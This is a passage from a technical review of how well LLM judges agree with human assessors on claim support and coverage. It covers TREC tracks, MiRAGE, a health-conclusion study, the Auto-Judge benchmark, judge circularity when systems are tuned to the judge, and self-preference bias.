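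Pradhan and colleagues' own results do not clearly support AC2 either. They compared six older judges with human raters on a scale from 1 to 4. On such a scale, AC2 can give partial credit for near misses, and its value depends on how much credit it gives. For GPT-4o, AC2 was 0.63 with one weighting and 0.78 with another, and alpha was 0.70. Alpha fell between the two AC2 values for five of the six judges, so it was not consistently lower than AC2. Unweighted kappa was only 0.35 for GPT-4o, partly because it counts a 3 and a 4 as a complete disagreement.

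Their advice to use several measures is better supported. LLaMA2-70B matched the human rating exactly in only 26% of cases, the lowest share of the six, and its kappa was 0.07. But its tau was 0.61, second only to GPT-4o's 0.66, so it mostly ranked better items above worse ones despite often giving the wrong score.

### Random errors and errors that favour one system

The TREC support experiment had a similar result at the level of systems: GPT-4o matched only 56% of the labels that assessors chose from scratch, yet system-level tau was above 0.88. A little algebra explains how this can happen. Let $p$ be the share of a system's claims that people consider supported. Suppose the judge accepts a share $h$ of the supported claims and a share $f$ of the unsupported ones. The system's expected score from the judge is

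$$s = hp + f(1 - p) = f + (h - f)p$$

If $h$ and $f$ are the same for every system, and $h$ is larger than $f$, the judge's errors shift the scores and narrow the gaps between systems, but a system with more supported claims always has a higher expected score.

For example, let $h$ be 0.9 and $f$ be 0.3. System A, with 60% of its claims supported, has an expected score of 0.66, and system B, with 50%, has 0.60. The judge mislabels about a fifth of the claims. If its errors are independent, it will rank B above A about one time in eight with 100 claims per system, and less than one time in a thousand with 1,000.

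More claims don't correct the ranking if the judge's error rates differ between systems. Suppose it accepts 50% of B's unsupported claims, perhaps because B writes more confidently, but still only 30% of A's. B's expected score rises to 0.70 and B overtakes A. Adding claims makes this wrong ranking more certain. Overall agreement with people falls from 81% to 76%, a drop few readers would find alarming in an audit.

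*ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) reports agreement between its judge and human graders on both single labels and whole answers. The benchmark has 9,045 questions whose answers are lists, such as the songs nominated for an award. The judge, GPT-OSS 120B, compares each item with a reference list, and each answer gets an F1 score. Human graders labelled 3,313 items in 571 answers from three models. They agreed with the judge on 92.8% of the items, with a kappa of 0.79. The Spearman correlation between human and automatic scores for whole answers was 0.96.

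These two figures are on different scales. The correlation is high partly because it averages over items, and partly because many answers are entirely wrong and easy to place at the bottom. On the full benchmark, for instance, the judge gave 39% of Claude Opus 4.6's answers a score of zero. The judge also ranked the three models in the same order as people did, but with three models this agreement covers only three pairs.

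Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's repeated runs show more directly that random errors average out. They had the same judge score three models' answers five times, with settings that let its output vary. Between 10% and 14% of the answers did not always get the same score, but no model's average over the 9,045 questions varied by more than 0.0017.

Changing the judge had a more lasting effect. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran rescored Claude Opus 4.6's answers with three models from Alibaba's Qwen family. Each judge's score differed from GPT-OSS 120B's by a little over 0.02 on a typical answer. With Qwen 3.5 9B, the differences went in both directions and left Claude's average almost unchanged. Qwen 3.5 4B raised the average by 0.008 and Qwen 3.5 27B by 0.015, about nine times the largest variation between repeated runs. Because they rescored only one model's answers, the test doesn't show whether a more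 lenient judge would have favoured some models over others.

The clinical audit does allow such a comparison, but only between LLM judges. Zhang and colleagues had two more models judge all the claims. Kappa with DeepSeek-V4-Flash was 0.79 for GPT-5-mini and 0.65 for Grok 4.3. Tau with DeepSeek's ranking of the 14 systems, calculated here from the tables of fully supported claims, was 0.91 for GPT-5-mini and 0.89 for Grok. Despite its much lower kappa, Grok ordered only one more of the 91 pairs of systems differently from DeepSeek than GPT-5-mini did.

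But Grok was not equally strict with every system. It lowered the score of Gemini 3.8 Flash by 20 percentage points and that of Claude Haiku 4.5 by only 5. The ranking stayed mostly the same, mainly because most of the systems' scores were far apart. In all five pairs that Grok reversed, the two systems' scores under DeepSeek were within about four points of each other.

An audit can detect whether a judge's error rates differ between systems only if it has enough human labels for each system. Zhang and colleagues' 70 labelled claims amount to five per system. Amatya and colleagues labelled 50 for each version of their model, but report agreement only for the pooled sample. If a judge accepted 30% of one system's unsupported claims and 50% of another's, the difference would have a standard error of about 14 points even with 25 such claims per system. An audit of that size could easily miss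 a bias large enough to reverse the ranking of two systems.

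## Why agreement can differ between support and coverage

Two studies compared LLM judges with people on both support and coverage, and neither consistently found less agreement on coverage, even though finding what an answer leaves out sounds harder than checking what it contains. In the first study, the better judge did about equally well on both when the sources were text. In the second, both the judges and the human experts did worse on support than on coverage.

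### Two tests of both decisions

*Seeing Through the MIRAGE* (Martin, Walden and colleagues, 2025) presents MiRAGE, a set of scores for answers written from text, audio or video. A language model splits an answer into short claims, and a judge then computes three main scores. Citation support is the share of the answer's claims that the cited documents back. Information precision is the share that any relevant document backs. Information recall is how much of a human-written list of facts the answer covers.

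The scores were tested on reports from RAGTIME, the multilingual TREC track, and on WikiVideo, where systems write articles from videos. The judges were Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and CLUE, a small model that handles text, sound and pictures. The table shows Kendall's tau between the automatic and human rankings.

| Test | Judge | Citation support | Information precision | Information recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
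| RAGTIME | MiRAGE with Qwen3.5 | 0.792 | 0.653 | 0.777 |
| RAGTIME | MiRAGE with CLUE | 0.713 | 0.368 | 0.737 |
| RAGTIME | Auto-ARGUE | 0.663 | no such score | 0.549 |
| WikiVideo | MiRAGE with Qwen3.5 | 0.267 | 0.733 | 0.762 |
| WikiVideo | MiRAGE with CLUE | −0.067 | 0.200 | 0.658 |

On RAGTIME, agreement with human annotations is almost the same for citation support and coverage. Which is higher differs between Qwen3.5 and CLUE, but differences of 0.02 mean little here, especially as the track's organisers had to use a model to fill in about a third of the human support labels. The WikiVideo values are even less certain because they come from ranking only three versions of one system on ten topics, which gives 30 pairs. If the published values are averages over the topics, as they appear to be, 0.733 means that four pairs were in the wrong order and 0.200 means that 12 were.

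Auto-ARGUE did worse than MiRAGE with Qwen3.5 on both decisions, and much worse on coverage. Martin and colleagues attribute this to Auto-ARGUE judging whole sentences instead of short claims. But its 0.663 for support is the value that the track's organisers report for their own judge, which used Llama 3 70B. The two systems therefore probably differed in the model they used as well as in the unit of text they judged.

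Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, had AI systems write a one-paragraph conclusion for each question drawn from Cochrane reviews, which summarise the medical evidence on a treatment. To test support, two doctors checked 129 facts from these conclusions against the full review and labelled each one supported, contradicted or not supported. To test coverage, they checked whether the system's paragraph contained each of 119 facts from the review authors' own conclusions. A third doctor settled disagreements. Each fact took about six minutes to check, and the checks covered only 13 generated conclusions.

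| Comparison | Support | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor with the other | 69.1%, kappa 0.52 | 83.2%, kappa 0.66 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with each doctor, averaged | 69.5%, kappa 0.51 | 85.4%, kappa 0.70 |
| GPT-5.4-mini with the final labels | 83.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash with the final labels | 79.7% | 87.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 with the final labels | 69.1% | 78.8% |

The last three rows use each model's best setting by F1. Jung and colleagues emphasise the F1 scores, which for GPT-5.4-mini were 0.837 on support and 0.868 on coverage. These scores are not comparable, because the first averages over three labels and the second appears to be for the label "supported" only.

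Agreement is higher for coverage than for support in every row. With samples this small, GPT-5.4-mini's seven-point gap against the final labels could be chance, but the 14-point gap in agreement between two doctors is less likely to be. The accuracies are also somewhat optimistic, because Jung and colleagues picked the best of 60 combinations of model, prompt and settings for each task using the same labels they used to report its accuracy.

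The best prompt for support included six worked examples, while the best prompt for coverage had none. Adding the examples raised GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy on support from 75.6% to 83.0%, but lowered it on coverage from 90.3% to 85.0%. In the published coverage scores, the judge without examples missed nine of the 45 facts that the conclusions contained and wrongly accepted two of the other 68. With examples, it missed seven and wrongly accepted ten. A team that tunes a prompt on one task and reuses it for the other may therefore get a worse judge without noticing.

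### How much text there is to search

A support decision usually involves one passage, while a coverage decision involves a whole answer, in which the fact may be spread over several sentences. Suppose the reference fact is that Marie Curie won Nobel Prizes in two different sciences, and an answer mentions the 1903 physics prize in its second sentence and the 1911 chemistry prize in its seventh. Someone who reads the whole answer will count the fact as covered, but a judge that takes one sentence at a time will mark it missing because neither sentence contains the whole fact.

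Metrics differ in how much of the answer they consider at once. Auto-ARGUE looks for nuggets sentence by sentence, MiRAGE compares each fact with the whole answer, and the coverage prompt of Jafari and colleagues allows the judge to combine several sentences. Some disagreement with human annotators can therefore come from the instructions, even if the judge reads every sentence correctly.

Checking every combination of statements is not practical, since an answer with 20 statements has 1,350 groups of one to three and over a million groups of any size. *LongRecall* (Ardestani, Kamalloo and Rafiei, 2025) narrows the search in stages. It first picks statements worded like the reference fact and has a language model check whether they state it, alone or together. If they don't, it tries statements with a similar meaning. In nearly all cases, three statements were enough to cover a fact.

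Support decisions can involve a long search too. In the health study, the doctors had to search a full Cochrane review to check one fact for support, but only a paragraph to check one for coverage. Jung and colleagues cite this longer search and the third label as reasons for the lower agreement on support. They gave the judge only the review's abstract and plain-language summary, so it would miss any support that appears only in the body of the review.

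Claims about missing information are an extreme case. To check the sentence "The videos don't say where the fire started", a judge would need to search every video. Martin and colleagues list such claims among the things MiRAGE does not capture.

### The reference list and the evidence

People can read an answer the same way and still give it different coverage scores because they disagree about what it should contain. Suppose two people each list three facts that an answer about the eruption of Vesuvius in AD 79 should include. The first lists the date, the towns it buried and the number of deaths. The second lists the date, the type of eruption and the rediscovery of Pompeii. An answer that gives only the first person's facts scores 3/3 on the first list and 1/3 on the second. An answer that gives only the second person's facts scores the reverse. Both people matched the facts correctly,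 but they rank the two answers in opposite orders. Neither list affects whether the cited sources support the answers.

Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, consider it practically impossible to define exactly which facts an answer should include. They instead measure coverage against a chosen set of source texts, keeping only the facts that a model rates as relevant. The coverage score still depends on the level of detail. On 500 questions from a Reddit forum, a method that turns the sources into many small questions gave gpt-oss-120b a score of 0.71, while a method that lists facts directly gave it 0.83. The two methods agreed on the most and least comprehensive of the five models, so here the difference in detail changed the scores more than the ranking.

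Published comparisons of support and coverage often differ in how many steps they test. In the 2024 TREC experiments, GPT-4o's per-topic agreement with the assessors was lower on coverage than on support precision when it wrote its own nugget lists, but slightly higher when it used the assessors' lists. The topics were not the same, however. The health study also used one fixed list per question, the review's conclusions, so differences between lists could not cause disagreement.

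Support has a similar problem when people and the judge use different evidence. In MiRAGE, the judge can check a claim against the cited document itself or against the reference facts that people found in that document. Using the reference facts takes less work, but people don't write down everything a document contains. If a report correctly cites an article for the number of fire engines at a blaze, but no annotator listed that number, a judge using the reference facts will mark the claim as unsupported.

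On RAGTIME, this change of evidence lowered tau for citation support from 0.792 to 0.533 with Qwen3.5 and from 0.713 to 0.081 with CLUE. The judge and the human labels were the same in both cases.

The same mismatch may explain citation support's low tau on WikiVideo, where annotators checked claims against all the relevant videos, not just the cited ones. Information precision uses the same evidence, and its tau was 0.733, compared with 0.267 for citation support. On RAGTIME, where annotators checked the cited documents, citation support had the higher tau of the two. Its low tau on WikiVideo therefore doesn't mean that the judge misread the citations.

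### Partial matches

When an answer contains most of a fact, a judge has to decide whether that is enough. Ardestani and colleagues compared their own labels with those of three language models on 80 pairs of facts from each of two datasets. In one pair, the generated answer correctly described the location of the town of Pittston but left out Luzerne County, which the reference fact names. The researchers accepted the match, but the models rejected it. In another, the reference included both communicating conflicts between values and explaining the basis of one's ideals, while the answer covered only the first. The researchers accepted this match too, and the models again rejected it.

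Most, but not all, of their disagreements went this way. One answer described the municipality of Apui where the reference meant the Apui Mosaic, a conservation area. The human annotators rejected it, but some of the models accepted it. In a legal example, the reference fact was that some workers without legal status may be unable to claim compensation for dismissal. The answer said that the labour law covers only legal employment. The models accepted that as the same principle, while the annotators wanted the fact stated explicitly.

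Agreement was high overall. Kappa between the human majority vote and Llama 3.3 70B, the model that came closest to it, was 0.87 on one dataset and 0.82 on the other. Each decision compared one reference fact with one generated fact, so nobody had to search through an answer. The annotators were also the paper's authors, so they presumably shared an idea of what counts as a match.

Support decisions leave similar room for interpretation. One fact in the health study was that antibiotics do not meaningfully shorten longer-term symptoms in children with acute respiratory infections or acute rhinosinusitis. The review reported no benefit for the common cold or for a long-lasting infected runny nose. Both doctors judged this close enough and labelled the fact supported. GPT-5.4-mini quoted the same passage but rejected the fact because the review did not use the word "rhinosinusitis" or measure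 quite the same outcome.

In a coverage example from the same study, the two doctors disagreed. The reference fact was that extra rehabilitation on top of the usual programme may help people after a stroke. The system's conclusion was that higher doses of therapy generally work better in the later phases of recovery. One doctor considered this sufficient, partly because the fact is hedged with "may". The other doctor and the judge did not find the idea of adding to usual care in the text.

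Clear rules reduce such disagreements but don't determine which answer is right. Martin and colleagues, for example, told their WikiVideo annotators to mark partly supported claims as unsupported.

### Splitting answers into claims

Precision has a different denominator for every answer because it depends on which claims the answer makes and how someone splits them. Suppose the evidence supports each claim from two systems with a probability of 0.9. System A puts one claim in each sentence and system B puts four. If the errors are independent, the expected share of fully supported sentences is 90% for A but only 0.9⁴, or 66%, for B. Both systems have a precision of 0.9 when scored claim by claim. Martin and colleagues object to sentence-level metrics for this reason, arguing that they favour unnaturally short sentences.

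The extraction step also makes errors. Two doctors assessed 469 facts that the health study's program had extracted from 200 sentences. They judged about 96% of the facts faithful to the text, but for almost one sentence in ten, the program had repeated a fact. If a system's best-supported claim is listed twice, the system's precision rises although its answer is no better.

A bad nugget distorts a ranking less than a badly extracted claim does, because all systems share the same nugget list. If a bad nugget is added to a list of nine and no system's answer contains it, every system's coverage falls by a tenth and their order stays the same. A badly extracted claim affects only the system whose answer it came from, so it can change the order.

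Agreement figures for support often leave out disagreement about what the claims are. In the health study, the doctors and the judge received the same extracted facts, so the kappa of 0.51 does not include such disagreement. RAGTIME is a better test because people labelled whole sentences while MiRAGE scored short claims. The two rankings of systems still had a tau of 0.792, so using different units need not reduce agreement much, at least when the scores are averages over many claims.

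### Where coverage judges go wrong

Dejl and colleagues tested three ways of finding what an answer omits. The first splits the answer and the sources into short statements and compares them in pairs. The second generates questions, answers them once from the sources and once from the answer, and compares the results. The third, which they call end-to-end, gives a language model everything at once and has it identify the covered and missing facts. They checked the best version of each method by hand on 50 samples from WikiContradict, a dataset of questions on which Wikipedia passages conflict.

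| Method | Samples with fully correct output |
|---|---|
| Comparing pairs of statements | 48% |
| Comparing answers to questions | 66% |
| End-to-end | 88% |

A single mistake makes an output incorrect, so these percentages measure accuracy on whole outputs, not individual facts. If each output involved ten independent decisions, a judge that got 93% of decisions right would get 48% of outputs right, and one that got almost 99% of decisions right would get 88%. The figures also include errors in the list of facts, since each method builds its own.

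Comparing statements in pairs did worst, even though it makes the most comparisons. It needs 2,360 of them for ten statements from the answer and 40 from the sources. The model often misjudges whether one statement implies the other, and Dejl and colleagues think this is because it is given each pair without the surrounding text.

The end-to-end method had trouble with longer texts. On ConflictBank, a second dataset with long passages, a reading of a few gpt-oss-120b outputs showed that the model sometimes failed to match facts that the answer and the source worded differently. The question method avoided this because both wordings lead to the same answer to a question. It also depended less on which model was used.

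LongRecall seems to show the opposite, because the single long prompt did much worse than the staged search when both used Gemini 1.5 Flash. On representative samples of pairs, switching from the single prompt to the staged search raised F1 from 0.52 to 0.86 on QAMPARI and from 0.36 to 0.80 on RoMQA, two datasets of questions with long lists of answers. On ExpertQA, where experts wrote the questions, F1 rose only from 0.42 to 0.53. With the single prompt, the model often matched a reference fact to itself instead of to a statement in the answer. On QAMPARI, it found 92% of the true matches, but only 36% of the matches it reported were correct.

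These results are compatible. LongRecall's long prompt required linking every reference fact to particular statements in the answer, and questions in RoMQA have 108 correct answers on average. Dejl and colleagues' prompt only required sorting facts into covered and missing, and their best version used a newer model, Llama 4. Their paired method also did not allow combining several statements from the answer, which LongRecall does.

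The evidence for LongRecall is weaker than it looks from the F1 scores, because the reference labels used to compute them apparently came from Llama 3.3 70B and not from people. Ardestani and colleagues had checked that model against their own labels on QAMPARI and ExpertQA, but not on RoMQA.

### Which differences come from the judge

Some coverage errors depend on the model. Ardestani and colleagues examined 50 difficult cases per dataset and ran LongRecall with two different models for the final check. Gemini 1.5 Flash wrongly accepted a match in 28% of the cases on all three datasets. Qwen 2.5 32B did so in only 6% to 14%, but with Qwen, LongRecall missed more real matches (8% to 16%, compared with 2% to 10% with Gemini). The metric's design was the same in both runs, so GPT-4o's strictness on nuggets and leniency on support do not show that coverage judges are inherently strict.

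A judge's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In the health study, raising GPT-5.4-mini's reasoning to the highest level increased the number of covered facts it missed from nine to 20 out of 45, while it wrongly accepted only one.

CLUE's results on WikiVideo also seem to depend on the judge. Coverage there compares two texts, but precision requires the judge to understand a video. CLUE's tau was 0.658 for coverage and 0.200 for information precision. In a separate test on claims that draw on both sound and picture, CLUE was right 70% of the time, where chance is 50%. With Qwen3.5 as the judge, tau for precision rose to 0.733 and the gap almost disappeared.

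The gap in the health study is different because it also appeared in the doctors' agreement with each other. On support, the doctors' kappa with each other was 0.52, and GPT-5.4-mini's kappa with them was 0.51. A better judge could hardly agree with both doctors much more than they agreed with each other, so most of the gap probably comes from the task. Merging "contradicted" and "not supported" into one label would show how much of the gap comes from the extra label and how much from the longer text.

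Agreement can also be higher for coverage or for support depending on what the human annotations measure. For WikiVideo, Martin and colleagues had three people mark each article from 1 to 5 for overall quality. With Qwen3.5 as the judge, tau with these marks averaged 0.666 for coverage but only 0.208 for precision checked against the videos. The judge is not the main reason for the lower figure, because when people checked the claims against the videos, tau between their support scores and the quality marks was 0.119. The instructions for the quality marks were to compare each article with a reference article and to penalise omissions under two of the five headings, and did not include watching the videos. A support metric can therefore be accurate and still correlate poorly with overall quality.

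This pattern did not hold on a second video dataset, WikiVideo-25, where the organisers of a shared task collected the quality marks. Tau was −0.199 for coverage and 0.050 for precision checked against the videos. Neither score was useful for predicting the marks, and coverage was worse.

Without human labels, nobody can separate such causes. Jafari and colleagues use LLM judges for both decisions and have a model build the list of facts and rate their importance, but they report no human check of either judge. They conclude that current models are better at precision than at recall, although three of the six models they tested had higher recall than precision on LongFact. On biographies, all six had precision between 6% and 14%. The models may have written mostly unsupported biographies, the search may have retrieved too little of Wikipedia, or the judge may have rejected claims that a person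 would accept. Having people label a few dozen claims would help distinguish these explanations, and labelling a similar sample of reference facts would do the same for recall.

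## Cross-task benchmarks and judges that share models with the systems they score

Each TREC track picks its own LLM judge, and the proposal *TREC Auto-Judge* notes that there is little evidence that these choices are the best ones. The resulting benchmark, Auto-Judge, runs the same judges on three TREC 2025 tracks. Farzi and colleagues then compare each judge's ranking of the systems in a track with that track's official ranking.

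The tracks include RAG, the multilingual RAGTIME, and DRAGUN, whose systems help readers decide whether to trust a news article. The data contain 28 runs on 30 topics for DRAGUN, 51 runs on 105 topics for RAG, and 59 runs on 122 topics for RAGTIME. Human assessments cover all the DRAGUN topics but only 22 RAG topics and 16 RAGTIME topics.

Farzi and colleagues temporarily withhold the official scores. Researchers submit their judge's output to an online service, which returns only the correlations, and the names of teams and runs stay hidden. Judges run before the human labels are public, so their models cannot have memorised the labels in training. The delay does not protect against a judge and a reference making the same mistakes, and this limitation matters for RAGTIME.

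### The same judges on three tracks

The main LLM judge is UMBRELA, which here rates the relevance of a whole answer from 0 to 3. On DRAGUN, Farzi and colleagues replaced it with a prompt to rate how well the report helps a reader assess the article's credibility. They ran both with Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. They also built a baseline without a language model. It adds up three measures of how well the answer's words match the topic's, and lowers the score of answers under 50 or over 500 words.

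The table gives system-level tau, followed by tau-AP, which puts more weight on the top of the ranking.

| Judge | DRAGUN, "supportive" score | RAG, strict vital score | RAGTIME, nugget coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without an LLM | 0.531 / 0.268 | 0.264 / 0.080 | 0.382 / 0.150 |
| LLM judge, Llama 3.1 | 0.395 / 0.336 | 0.486 / 0.212 | 0.691 / 0.466 |
| LLM judge, Qwen2.5 | 0.432 / 0.362 | 0.507 / 0.333 | 0.673 / 0.439 |

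On DRAGUN, a baseline using word matching and length put about 77% of run pairs in the official order, compared with 70% and 72% for the LLM judges. Farzi and colleagues suspect that the different task explains this, but they did not test it. The baseline's lead over the better LLM judge is only about 19 of 378 pairs, and the 28 runs come from only nine teams, so another set of systems could easily reverse the result.

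The baseline also has the lowest tau-AP on DRAGUN. It ranked the full list of systems better than the LLM judges did but made more of its mistakes near the top, so a team looking for the best system would have done better with an LLM judge. On the other two tracks, the baseline came last on both measures.

### Who made the official scores?

According to its website, TREC Auto-Judge uses each track's official leaderboard as the ground truth, but not all of these leaderboards are based only on human judgments. DRAGUN's assessors wrote down what readers would need to know and judged the reports by hand. On the RAG track, assessors matched nuggets for only 20 runs, so a reference covering all 51 runs would have to include automatic scores.

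RAGTIME is the most complicated case. Its scoring follows ARGUE, the framework that Mayfield and colleagues proposed for machine-written reports. As Martin and colleagues summarise it, each sentence earns or loses credit for the report depending on whether its citations support it and whether it answers a question from a prepared list. A sentence that repeats an earlier point needs no new citation. The rules also allow for a report that correctly states that the documents don't answer a question.

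Auto-ARGUE uses a language model to make these decisions. It still needs a list of questions and answers, so Li and colleagues describe using it with human-written lists as only partially automated.

For each request, RAGTIME's teams wrote a short report of up to 2,000 characters and a long one of up to 10,000. Lawrie and colleagues had people assess the short reports but considered human assessment of the long ones too expensive, so they scored those with Auto-ARGUE. They also ran Auto-ARGUE on the short reports to see how closely its results matched the human assessments.

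| RAGTIME scores | Who wrote the nuggets | Who judged sentence support | Who matched the nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short reports, human evaluation | people | people for 68% of the labels, GPT-5 Mini for 32% | people |
| Short reports, Auto-ARGUE | people | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B |
| Long reports, Auto-ARGUE | people | Llama 3 70B | Llama 3 70B |

GPT-5 Mini's labels also affect the human coverage scores, because a nugget counts as covered only if the citations support the sentence that contains it. They affect coverage less than support. Tau with the official coverage ranking was 0.818 when Lawrie and colleagues treated every missing support label as "supported" and 0.998 when they treated every one as "not supported".

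Auto-Judge uses the automatic scores as its RAGTIME reference. Farzi and colleagues describe their reference in general terms as human annotation, but state in their results that Auto-ARGUE, running on Llama 3.3 70B, produced the official RAGTIME scores. Tran, McCarthy and colleagues developed judges on the same data, and in *UNH @ Rag4Reports* they also describe the reference as derived from Auto-ARGUE, with very few preliminary human judgments.

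Auto-ARGUE is a rough substitute for the assessors, with a tau of 0.663 on support, 0.549 on coverage, and 0.622 on F1, which combines the two scores. Among the short reports, Auto-ARGUE ranked the run hltime-gpt5.searcher first on coverage with a score of 0.500, while the human evaluation ranked it 15th with 0.176.

### What agreement with Auto-ARGUE measures

Farzi and colleagues also tested a support judge on RAGTIME. It borrows Auto-ARGUE's own prompt, which asks for a yes or no on whether a cited document supports the sentence, and runs it on Llama 3.1. Its score is

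$$\text{sentence support} = \frac{\text{sentences whose citations all get a "yes"}}{\text{sentences with citations}}$$

Tau with the official sentence-support scores was 0.465, far below the 0.691 that UMBRELA reached on nugget coverage. The support judge and its reference share a prompt and differ mainly in the version of Llama, so 0.465 mostly measures how well Auto-ARGUE's results can be reproduced. The gap is therefore not evidence that language models are worse at checking citations than at judging content.

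By that standard, 0.465 is surprisingly low. Farzi and colleagues attribute the gap to the model version and to a different way of combining the labels. The denominator may be one such difference, since Lawrie and colleagues define sentence support as a share of all the report's sentences, not just the cited ones. Many runs also had almost the same score. On the short reports, Auto-ARGUE gave nine runs from one team support scores between 0.466 and 0.505, and small changes in the labels could reorder them.

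UMBRELA's 0.691 indicates that its general relevance ratings rank systems much as Auto-ARGUE's nugget counts do, but it does not measure how well either agrees with people. When Lawrie and colleagues compared Auto-ARGUE with people, agreement was higher on support than on coverage, whereas in Auto-Judge it was higher on coverage.

Suppose people rank three systems A, B, C, but the model that produced the reference ranking overrates C's style and ranks them C, A, B. A judge built on the same model makes the same mistake and gets a tau of 1 with the reference, while a judge that ranks the systems exactly as people do gets −0.33.

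Known correlations do put limits on an unknown one. Write $\tau_{JR}$ for tau between judge and reference, $\tau_{RH}$ for tau between reference and humans, and $\tau_{JH}$ for tau between judge and humans. A pair on which the judge and the humans differ must be one on which the reference differs from exactly one of them. Without ties, it follows that

$$\tau_{JR} + \tau_{RH} - 1 \;\le\; \tau_{JH} \;\le\; 1 - |\tau_{JR} - \tau_{RH}|$$

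If the RAGTIME values came from the same runs and topics, UMBRELA's tau with the human coverage ranking could be anywhere from 0.24 to 0.86, and the support judge's could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.80. These ranges overlap almost completely, so either judge could agree more closely with the human ranking.

Tran and colleagues tested several judges against both kinds of reference. They developed the judges on the Auto-Judge data and then entered them in a shared task at the 2026 RAG4Reports workshop. The task used RAGTIME reports that human annotators had judged.

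| Judge | Tau with automatic nugget coverage | Tau with automatic citation support | Tau with the human-based ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small classifier that checks each sentence's first citation | 0.245 | 0.527 | 0.558 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, rating whether the retrieved documents answer its own questions | 0.613 | 0.452 | 0.468 |
| GPT-4o-mini with a five-item checklist of content | 0.669 | −0.048 | 0.299 |
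| Length of the report | 0.208 | 0.195 | 0.222 |

A developer who chose by automatic nugget coverage would have picked the checklist, which agreed with the human-based ranking only slightly better than report length did. The checklist ignores citations, which that ranking weighted heavily, so Auto-ARGUE's errors are not the only reason for the drop. But the simplest baselines came last under both references, and Tran and colleagues consider the automatic one a useful first filter.

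Weak evidence suggests that a shared model family also raises agreement. Qwen2.5 had the higher tau on DRAGUN and RAG, while Llama 3.1 had the higher tau on RAGTIME, where a Llama model had made the reference. Farzi and colleagues find this unsurprising. But Llama's tau on nugget coverage is only 0.018 higher, and Qwen has the higher Pearson's $r$ on the same scores (0.953 to 0.935). When Farzi and colleagues combined UMBRELA with the support judge to predict RAGTIME's F1, Qwen's relevance ratings also gave a higher tau than Llama's (0.579 to 0.532).

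### When systems use the judge

Even a judge that people have validated can become unreliable once developers build it into their systems. Clarke and Dietz (2024) raise this circularity objection about UMBRELA and document search in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*. A program that grades passages for relevance can also sort them by grade, so if the rules allow any automatic method, a team can sort its results with the same judge that will later score them.

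On the TREC 2024 retrieval task, UMBRELA's ranking of 75 systems had a tau of 0.89 with the human ranking. A team at the University of Waterloo designed a run called uwc1 to exploit automatic scoring. The team pooled the results of 15 earlier runs and had GPT-4o grade and compare the passages. The run placed 5th under UMBRELA's labels but 28th under the human labels.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if every team did something similar. They re-sorted all the systems' results by UMBRELA's labels and scored them again.

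| Systems compared, ranked by human labels | Tau, original systems | Tau, after re-sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |

Among the top five systems, tau after re-sorting was −0.40, though this is based on only ten pairs. Twelve systems had automatic scores above 0.95 but scored between 0.68 and 0.72 under human labels.

Re-sorting also improved the systems according to the human labels, so the judge was a good component. But using it inside the systems made it a poor measure of them. Once every system has removed the errors that UMBRELA can detect, the automatic scores cluster near the maximum, and only people can find the remaining errors.

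The simulation is close to a worst case, because the systems used exactly the labels that later scored them. Real teams would run their own model and get somewhat different labels. The human labels covered only 27 queries and measured relevance, not support for claims. But part of the problem was present before any re-sorting, when tau was 0.89 over all the original systems and 0.51 among the best 20.

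*Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) extends the objection to systems that write cited reports. It finds that knowledge of the judge can raise a system's automatic scores far more than its real quality, so a judge's past agreement with people may not hold for new systems. *The Progress Illusion* (2025) reports a problem that does not depend on tuning. The evaluators it tested ranked systems well only within certain ranges of capability, even when the overall correlation was high.

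### Do judges favour their own model?

A judge might also prefer text from its own model even if no one has tuned the system. Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024) measured such preferences in *JuStRank* by having 48 judges score the answers of 63 systems to 500 prompts. Forty of the judges combined one of ten language models with one of four ways of asking for a verdict, such as a score from 0 to 100 or a comparison with another answer. The other eight were reward models, which are trained to predict which answers people prefer. The reference was a ranking from human votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two anonymous answers.

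The best judge, Qwen2.5 72B, reached a tau of 0.83. A reward model with only 8 billion parameters reached 0.82, the same as GPT-4o. How the judge was asked mattered almost as much as which model was used. Judges that were better at comparing single answers were not always better at ranking systems.

To find out why, Gera and colleagues calculated each judge's bias towards each system. If $w(a, b)$ is the share of comparisons in which system $a$ beats system $b$, the bias towards $a$ is

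$$B_a = \text{average over } b \text{ of } \big[w_{\text{judge}}(a,b) - w_{\text{human}}(a,b)\big]$$

If people prefer A to B 50% of the time and A to C 60% of the time, while the judge prefers A 60% and 80% of the time, the judge's bias towards A is the average difference, 0.15. Some judges exaggerate every gap between systems, which raises the win rates of strong systems and lowers those of weak ones without changing the order, so Gera and colleagues corrected for this. After the correction, judges whose bias varied more from system to system tended to have a lower tau (correlation −0.56).

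Much of this bias was unrelated to the judge's own model. Most judges overrated Athene-70B, and many ranked it first. Humans ranked GPT-4-0613 27th, but its median rank from the judges was 38th. Gera and colleagues found some cases of a judge favouring its own model, but no consistent effect. The human votes came from different prompts than the judges saw. The two sets were meant to be similar, but some of the measured bias may come from differences between them.

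*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* avoids that problem by having newer judges score the same answers that people had voted on. Three of its five judges, Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, favoured systems from their own provider. For example, Claude Opus 4 was seventh of nine systems in the human ranking, but Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 put it fourth. Claude Haiku 4.5 underrated Anthropic's systems. GPT-6 Luna showed no clear preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly overrated Anthropic's, so using a judge from another company does not rule out bias.

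Haiku and Flash-Lite each agreed with the human votes on 22 of the 23 pairs of systems where those votes showed a clear preference. Both got the same pair wrong, so requiring them to agree before drawing a conclusion changed nothing. Requiring either of them to agree with Luna removed most of Luna's errors but gave a conclusion for only 8 of the 23 pairs. Without human votes, a user could not have known which judge was unreliable.

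### Cost, fresh topics and consistency

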